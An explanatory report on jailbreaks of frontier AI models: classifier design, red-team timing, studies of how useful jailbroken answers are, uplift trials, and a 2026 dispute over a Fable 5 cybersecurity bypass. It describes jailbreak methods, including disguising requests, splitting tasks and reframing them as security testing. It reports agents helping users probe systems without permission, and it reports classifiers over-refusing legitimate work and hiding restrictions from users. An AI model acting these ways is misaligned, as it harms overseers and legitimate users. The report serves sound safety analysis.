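Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier's threshold low, and the resulting "safety margin" also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose the requests Anthropic most wants to stop score above 60 out of 100, and the classifier blocks everything above 30. A disguise that lowers every score by 20 points only gets requests through if they originally scored below 50. A dangerous request that scored 65 now scores 45, so the classifier still blocks it. A disguise that lowers scores by 40 points would get that request through. In Anthropic's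 view, most jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were of the weaker kind, which does not overcome the margin.

### How long experts take to break a system

The UK AI Security Institute attacks AI companies' systems, with their cooperation, before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on the first system across requests related to biological misuse. The second system required a new one, which took experts over seven hours to develop, about 40 times as long.

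AISI links the improvement in some systems to better safety training, added monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers find, but it doesn't separate their effects. It also expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours. However, this compares only two systems in one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some other recent systems, and even the well-protected systems were often easier to break on subjects other than biology.

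In a public competition, more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The effort a company put into its safeguards appeared to matter more.

AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and it kept finding them in 2026. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI wrote in its report on GPT-5.6 that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's release, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks also worked on long tasks in which the model used tools. This does not show that the time needed has fallen from the seven hours of 2025, because the subject and the system were different, but it gives no sign that the time has kept growing at the earlier rate.

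Hours of expert work may also become a poor measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also automate the search. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue after release.

### Raising the cost of an attack

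If someone can break every system, these results show at most that some have become more expensive to break. How much that helps depends on the attacker. Seven hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $700, and 100 hours costs $10,000. Either cost would stop many people acting on impulse, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

A universal jailbreak also has to be found only once. The person who finds it can reuse it or share it, and a novice who copies it needs none of the expert's hours. The developer limits this by finding and blocking the technique quickly. A jailbreak that took 100 hours to find isn't worth the effort if it stops working the next day, but it may be if it works for months. Both OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's posts on Fable 5 describe round-the-clock teams that respond to newly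 reported jailbreaks.

Searching for a jailbreak also exposes the attacker. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, participants made about 53,000 queries for every high-risk jailbreak of the older system. Anthropic had invited them, so they could fail as often as they liked, but an ordinary customer would risk losing their account. Classifiers and account checks therefore make each other more effective.

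Making jailbreaks harder doesn't guarantee that none will succeed. If a single success would be catastrophic, a developer would need to know who might attack and what resources they would have, which it can't learn from a bounty programme.

### Blocking legitimate work

False alarms fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. Suppose a classifier refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all of these come from the 1% of users who work in chemistry or biology. Those users would see 5% of their requests refused. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions than in general use. False alarms can also increase from one classifier to the next. The classifier that Anthropic added before it restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026 flagged more harmless coding requests than the previous one.

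Users can't easily object to a block they can't see. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users when it did so. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised, made the restriction visible and warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

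More precise rules can prevent some of these mistakes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a cybersecurity update that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but still diverts requests to write exploits for them. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of its programming tool about 60% less often per session.

A more precise classifier can't tell a researcher from an attacker if both would send the same words. Developers then need to know who is asking, which is the purpose of vetted access. The classifier in the million-request example is 190 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a flagged request has about a 2% chance of being harmful. That chance falls to 0.02% among vetted laboratories, where perhaps one request in a million is harmful, and rises to 66% among accounts with a suspicious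 history, where one in 100 might be. The same message can therefore justify different decisions for different users.

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, to people it has checked. Working with the US government, it has enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, and it planned to add Mythos-class models to its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and then to expand access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

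Vetting favours people with an established employer over students and independent researchers, and at launch Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of organisations in the United States. A vetted person can also turn out to be malicious or lose control of an account, so the other safeguards still matter for vetted users. Anthropic keeps its restrictions on unrelated subjects for those in the life sciences programme.

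### Requests spread over several conversations

An exchange classifier reads one conversation at a time, so it may miss a harmful project that a user spreads over many conversations, each of which looks harmless by itself. Lowering the classifier's threshold doesn't solve this, because the missing evidence is in the other conversations.

OpenAI responded by letting Astra's safeguards look at more than one conversation, especially for accounts it considers high risk. Both companies also monitor use afterwards, when they have more time and evidence than a classifier that must decide before the model generates the next token. This monitoring works best against projects that take weeks and many requests, which are also the projects that most require a universal jailbreak.

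The records are still hard to interpret. Ten flags on one account could come from a persistent attacker or from a virologist doing legitimate research. An attacker can also split the work between accounts, or between companies, in which case no single company sees all of it.

Monitoring across conversations requires someone to keep the conversations, which many businesses don't want an AI company to do. Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the records on cloud systems the customer controls. By default the customer, not Anthropic, does any human review. This protects the customer's privacy but relies on the customer to investigate its own staff.

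### Dependence on the developer's servers

These safeguards don't apply to someone who downloads and runs an open-weight model, and AISI found little progress in protecting such models. Someone blocked by the classifiers on the most capable closed models can wait until an open model has the same abilities.

AISI replies that a delay can be valuable. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the time after defenders learn of a dangerous ability and before malicious users can easily get it. During that time, software companies can repair flaws and governments can prepare. But the buffer may be short. In mid-2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

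## 2024 to 2026: how useful the unlocked answers are

Classifiers, vetting and delays have drawbacks, so they are justified only if the answers they withhold would help someone do harm. Many early jailbreak tests counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse. From 2024, researchers began to check whether the answers were any good. Others ran controlled trials to test whether people with a model could do more than people with a search engine.

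### Complying without helping

A model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. A disguise can make the question harder, because a model that has to decode a cipher and stay in character can make more mistakes. Sometimes the model also lacks the information. A model that wasn't trained on the Calder & Finch recipe can still write a fluent recipe for syrup, and a user who doesn't know the real one can't tell that it's wrong.

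Researchers had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and had published the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack, read the full answers and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Their alternative, StrongREJECT, combines 313 forbidden questions with a grading method that scores usefulness as well as willingness. The grader is a language model. It decides whether an answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

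$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

With made-up ratings, four answers to a request for the syrup recipe might score as follows:

| Answer | Refused | Specific (1–5) | Convincing (1–5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A polite refusal | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheerful agreement, but no recipe | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The right ingredients without quantities | No | 3 | 4 | 0.63 |
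| A detailed recipe with every quantity wrong | No | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A grader that only looked for refusals would count the last three answers as equal successes. To test the StrongREJECT grader, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 answers and compared its scores with the median ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grader overrated the answers by 0.01 on average, while a program that searched for refusal phrases overrated them by 0.48. Only two of 37 jailbreaks averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o when scored with StrongREJECT. The model was still easy to break, because an attacker who used the most effective jailbreak for each question would have averaged 0.95.

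The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method, which rates how convincing an answer is without checking whether it is correct. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the grading instructions, which also tell the grader to choose the higher rating when in doubt. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the irrelevant text many jailbreaks produce can distort the score. Its method first removes this text and then checks whether the rest fully answers the question. The method agreed with human labels on 97% of 330 answers, but it also has no answer key to check the answers against.

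### Accuracy lost under jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more likely to comply. To separate the two effects, they sent disguised questions to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to comply tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions when they were disguised the same way.

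Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions about mathematics, and multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous biology, and then attacked those refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training and reworded arithmetic problems to mention subjects such as bombs. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

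$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. Leaving out refusals keeps answer quality separate from how often the attack works.

The tax varied widely between attacks. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds, the tax was 91%, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. The largest tax in any of the tests was 92%, but for Claude 3.5 Haiku it was at most 26%. Fine-tuning the refusal away or filling the prompt with examples reduced the Llama model's accuracy only slightly. The model lost no accuracy when the researchers cancelled the instruction to refuse,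 so that instruction had not removed its ability to solve the problems.

An attack's success rate did not predict its jailbreak tax, and both matter to an attacker. Suppose one attack gets 90 of 100 questions answered, with 30% of the answers correct, while another gets only 20 answered, with 90% correct. The first gives 27 correct answers and 63 wrong ones, and the second gives 18 correct and 2 wrong. A novice can't tell which answers are wrong, so the attack that fails more often may be more useful to them.

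The rewriting attack that did so badly on mathematics was among the most effective in the StrongREJECT tests. The two findings are probably compatible, because a reworded open question can still get a specific and convincing answer, while a mathematics problem has only one correct answer and a slip anywhere in the reasoning can lead to a wrong one. It is less clear which kind of question real misuse resembles. Huang and colleagues object that mathematics and multiple-choice biology may not represent malicious requests accurately.

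### Newer models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), by four researchers at Anthropic, reported much smaller losses. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of harmless but difficult science questions, mostly in biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards in its bounty programme or for government institutes. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result.

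Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. In that setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found no benefit from greater capability when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks explains much of the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 encode the text, and better models decode more of it. In a sample of transcripts from three models, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers. The attacks that reduced accuracy most in the 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues had a second model rewrite the request, and Zhu and colleagues used none of these. If rewriting garbles a problem,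 even a very capable model can't recover the original. Garbling can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nikolić and colleagues sometimes told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged, and large losses remained.

Taking the best of ten ways of asking also made the 2026 losses smaller. Attackers would try different wordings too, but without an answer key they couldn't pick the best one as reliably. Some of the 2025 attacks already caused almost no loss, so the 2026 result extends a pattern already visible in 2025.

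Jailbreaks hurt reasoning more than recall. The Claude models lost an average of 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. Small losses can add up over a long task. If a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 90% of the time and nobody catches its errors, it gets all ten right 35% of the time. With a loss of 7.7% per step, that falls to 16%, and with a loss of 33.1%, it falls below 1%. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average.

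The most worrying result came from the automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026. It adds text that misleads the classifier but leaves the question intact, so the model can ignore the addition and answer normally. With this text added, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. On 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model. The test covered only the classifier, not the account monitoring that might detect someone searching for such text. Most of the other jailbreaks in the study no longer get past current classifiers.

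Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe. They tested only Claude models and assumed that capability losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Even so, a developer who wants to count on this loss now has to measure it for the particular model, attack and task.

### Is the knowledge public anyway?

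An accurate answer may still give an attacker nothing new. Models learn mostly from public text, so papers, textbooks and search results also contain much of what they refuse to explain. Souly and colleagues chose StrongREJECT's questions so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. A perfect score on their test therefore doesn't show that a jailbreak unlocked anything hard to find. Nikolić and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, also say it is often unclear whether an attacker could have got the help elsewhere.

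Critics of broad restrictions conclude that refusal mainly hinders legitimate users. In their view, it delays someone determined to do harm by an hour but takes a useful tool away from a biologist who sets off the classifiers every day. The evaluation group METR (2026) expects refusals of scientific questions to matter more as models become more useful for research.

Supporters of restrictions reply that having access to information is different from having an expert to consult. Suppose the internet contains a hundred recipes that claim to be the Calder & Finch syrup. A good assistant could work out which one is plausible, replace an ingredient the user can't buy, and explain why the first batch turned cloudy. No page contains that help, because it depends on what the user has and what went wrong. Models already do well on written tests of troubleshooting. METR notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's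 o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialties.

If public information were enough, people with a model would do no better than people with only a search engine. An uplift trial tests this by giving two groups internet access but only one of them a model.

### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 novices, who worked on difficult biology problems at a computer for up to 13 hours. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times. Scores on three of the tests show where the models helped:

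| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

On the first two tests, novices with models beat experts who had far more time to train but only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On the third, models gave no benefit, but both groups had received the research paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search the literature, which suggests that much of the models' help on the other tests came from finding the right source. The evidence is weak because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If it holds up, it partly supports both sides, since the decisive knowledge was public but novices needed help to find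 it.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The novices had to decide which answers to trust, and they often chose badly.

Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The researchers take this as evidence that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because they inferred the lack of difficulty largely from what participants wrote about their work, and a test question about laboratory methods may not look like a request for a weapon. They also observe that people recognise a refusal and try another route, while a plausible wrong answer can waste their time. A developer could use false answers on purpose for this reason, but they would also mislead every scientist whose request its classifiers flagged by mistake.

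Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory, run by the nonprofit Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Half could use the leading models of the time with the developers' safety classifiers turned off, so they didn't need to get past those.

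Only four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

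People with models also got further. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. But on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube, which is also public, as more helpful than any single model. This fits the view that much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching.

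The result surprised people who had relied on written tests. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey, taken before the trial, of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and skilled forecasters. They predicted that 27% of the participants with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without.

The UK AI Security Institute has been more positive about how much models help. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The UK government announced that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. The first finding is consistent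 with the Active Site trial, since a person can write a good plan and fail to carry it out. The second is harder to assess because five people in the trial completed the core tasks with only the internet, so a novice's success with a model isn't evidence of uplift without a comparison group.

None of these trials measures what a malicious expert could do with a model. METR points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. Trial results also go out of date quickly. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. The trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so it measures separate skills, not the chance that a novice could carry out a whole project.

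### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a model can do the work itself, and the results have changed faster. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people below expert level attempted three simulated attacks, with about half of the participants using AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical skills, but neither difference was statistically significant. Almost no one completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

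This trial also gives a rough idea of how much refusals slow an attacker down. Half of the participants with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial doesn't show how many attacks these refusals would have prevented.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and react to the results. With the publicly available Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

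In the first study, a person had to understand the model's advice, carry it out and describe what went wrong. The agent did all of this itself, so the user's lack of skill mattered much less. The models were also newer, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The challenges were easier than most real attacks because they had fixed goals and no one was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may also be helping defenders, which their test could not measure.

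Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied people using an agent on a more open-ended task. They paired 40 participants, mainly by experience in penetration testing, which is attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Everyone had eight hours to examine the same simulated network, but only one member of each pair could use Claude Code with a model from DeepSeek. Participants with AI scored an average of 66 points for the weaknesses they found, compared with 27 for the others. A weakness in the internal part of the network was found by 65% of those with AI and 15% of those without.

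The agent working alone scored 76 but never got into the internal network, so people still contributed something. The highest individual score, 158, went to a participant without AI. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI tested systems they had no permission to touch, compared with two of the others. An agent can therefore exceed its instructions even when its user means no harm. The study measured what AI adds for people with some training, so it doesn't establish how far a complete novice would get.

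Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it rarely refused authorised security work, and a criminal could choose a model for the same reason.

### Misuse with and without a jailbreak

The best-known misuse involving a jailbreak is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to the company, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions.

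The attackers got past Claude's safety training by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into tasks that each looked harmless. They mostly used existing public tools, so Claude gave them labour and speed more than secret knowledge. They also had to check its claims, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. These details come from Anthropic's own investigation, and some outside security researchers complained that the company published too little technical evidence for them to verify its account.

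Other misuse needs no jailbreak because each request is acceptable by itself. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They asked for help with applications, interviews and programming, as many honest users do. Stronger refusal training would not have stopped them, because the harm came from who they were and where their wages went.

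A user may also get public information that the developer's rules allow. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said a man who had blown up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning it. OpenAI replied that the model had given him warnings along with information already available on the internet. He might have found the same information with a search engine, so the case is poor evidence that ChatGPT made the attack easier, but it does show that some people planning violence consult these systems.

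Public cases can't show how common each kind of misuse is. Companies can only report what they detect, and they can't see what people do with downloaded models. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online. To help judge safeguards, the database would have to record whether the attacker needed a jailbreak and what the model contributed that the attacker couldn't have found or done without it.

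## June and July 2026: a model withdrawn over a jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much one jailbreak helped an attacker, and as a result two of the company's models were offline for almost three weeks. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. The government imposed export controls on both on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic then published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, so that companies and officials could judge future ones by the same criteria.

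### Before the release

Officials were uneasy about these models before anyone reported a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the unease to an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic released in April. It could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic first gave it to 12 American companies, in a programme called Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers found the same flaws. The government later approved Anthropic's proposed list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. According to the Washington Post, Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

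Anthropic and the administration had also clashed over military use. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon refused. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. After the June order, according to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner said the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic" and questioned whether its security concerns were objective.

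According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards to test them, and none had found a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it within days to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak unlocked too few kinds of request to count as universal.

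### Amazon's report and the government's order

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. In the days after Fable 5's release, Amazon's researchers tested the model, found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call about something else to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

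On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed shortly after 5 p.m., requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

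The government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The powers it cited were not designed for systems that people use over the internet without receiving a copy, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

The dispute over who belonged in Glasswing seems a more likely reason than the bypass for the order to include Mythos 5. Approved users of Mythos 5 already had many of the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to withhold, so bypassing those safeguards gave them nothing new.

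### The case for acting

Anthropic itself had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking to release to the public, and Fable 5 was such a model with safeguards around it. If the safeguards failed, anyone with an account might gain abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told officials that its researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that officials feared people could get around the protections against biological weapons as well as those against cyberattacks.

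The bypass was also easy. The researchers essentially asked the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, with no cipher or fictional character. The model identified several flaws and, in one case, also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concern centred on these demonstrations, known as proofs of concept. If researchers found such a simple method within days of the release, officials could reasonably suspect that there were others.

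Anthropic's published rules partly support the officials. The rules list exploit development among the high-risk requests that Fable 5 should block, and a working demonstration is at least close to an exploit. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case. So the safeguards may have failed at something they were designed to do, even if this answer was of little use to an attacker.

The government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report relayed by Fortune (2026). That would have been far more serious, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Without evidence, the allegation adds little to the officials' case.

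### The case against a withdrawal

Anthropic replied that the bypass had given Amazon's researchers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere. Over the next two weeks, it reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic reported that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the proof of concept did so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Fable 5. The company had already said in its 12 June statement that other public models needed no bypass to find the flaws it had seen demonstrated.

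This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless, or at least no more harmful than what models already on sale could produce. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could do on much harder code, with flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Other models found the easy flaws, but that doesn't show whether Fable 5 would have found the hard ones or whether a classifier would have stopped it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique abilities, but the published comparison covers only the answers the researchers obtained.

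Several security experts sided with Anthropic. The best placed to judge was Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who has held two government advisory roles and used to work at Microsoft. She had read Amazon's report, though Anthropic, the company under suspicion, had chosen her to review it (Fortune, 2026). She agreed that the bypass was easy, but said the prompts were designed to support defensive work and judged that Fable 5 was more useful to defenders than the technique was to attackers. She argued that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster.

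She also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the effort. The letter had more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media reported that they wrote that the bypass only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability, and that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

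That last point helped Anthropic's case against the order but contradicted its claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If the signatories are right, even a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have mattered less than officials feared. But if Anthropic's claim is correct, officials had good reason to care whether the safeguards held, and the dispute is over whether this bypass showed that they didn't.

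### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted more than a repair and insisted that Anthropic build guardrails for Fable 5 that no one could bypass. Many AI security experts told the same reporters that every current model is vulnerable to some form of jailbreak and that nobody knows of a technical fix.

CNAS gives the usual explanation for jailbreaks, that a safeguard trained on examples only approximates the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. In its June statement, Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that people would probably find universal ones eventually. It warned that if the government required every developer to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

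The Amazon technique also raises a problem that even a perfect classifier would not solve. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and the repair usually reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit just by studying a security patch. A developer that lets a model repair code therefore can't guarantee that users learn nothing about the code's weaknesses, and has to decide how much of this knowledge to give out.

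Still, the demand makes sense as a position on which models the public should have. If one failure could be catastrophic and no safeguard is perfect, a company should offer the model only to people it has checked. But that amounts to banning public access to models above some level of ability, and a government that wants such a ban needs to specify the level and apply it to every company. The June order named two models from one company. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a law with a fair and transparent process.

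### How the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June. Talks reached an impasse two days later, according to Herrera and Nolan, but by 18 June Politico was reporting work on a deal that would include a joint way of judging jailbreaks. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

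*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lutnick's stated terms required Anthropic to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. The company also promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the repairs, but officials did not get unbreakable safeguards.

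The technical fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure covers one known technique, not adaptive attacks. The company also says that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department had acted against a model whose old safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

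When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported, so an attacker looking for those flaws might lose very little unless Opus 4.8's safeguards intervene. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that it only needs to withhold what other models can't do, but it makes the new classifier seem more like a concession to the government than a way to stop attackers.

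Anthropic said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't give a rate. The increase was probably hard to avoid, because the technique looked so much like ordinary work. A classifier can learn to spot a strange cipher without flagging many honest users, since few of them write in cipher, but requests to repair code are among the most common that programmers make.

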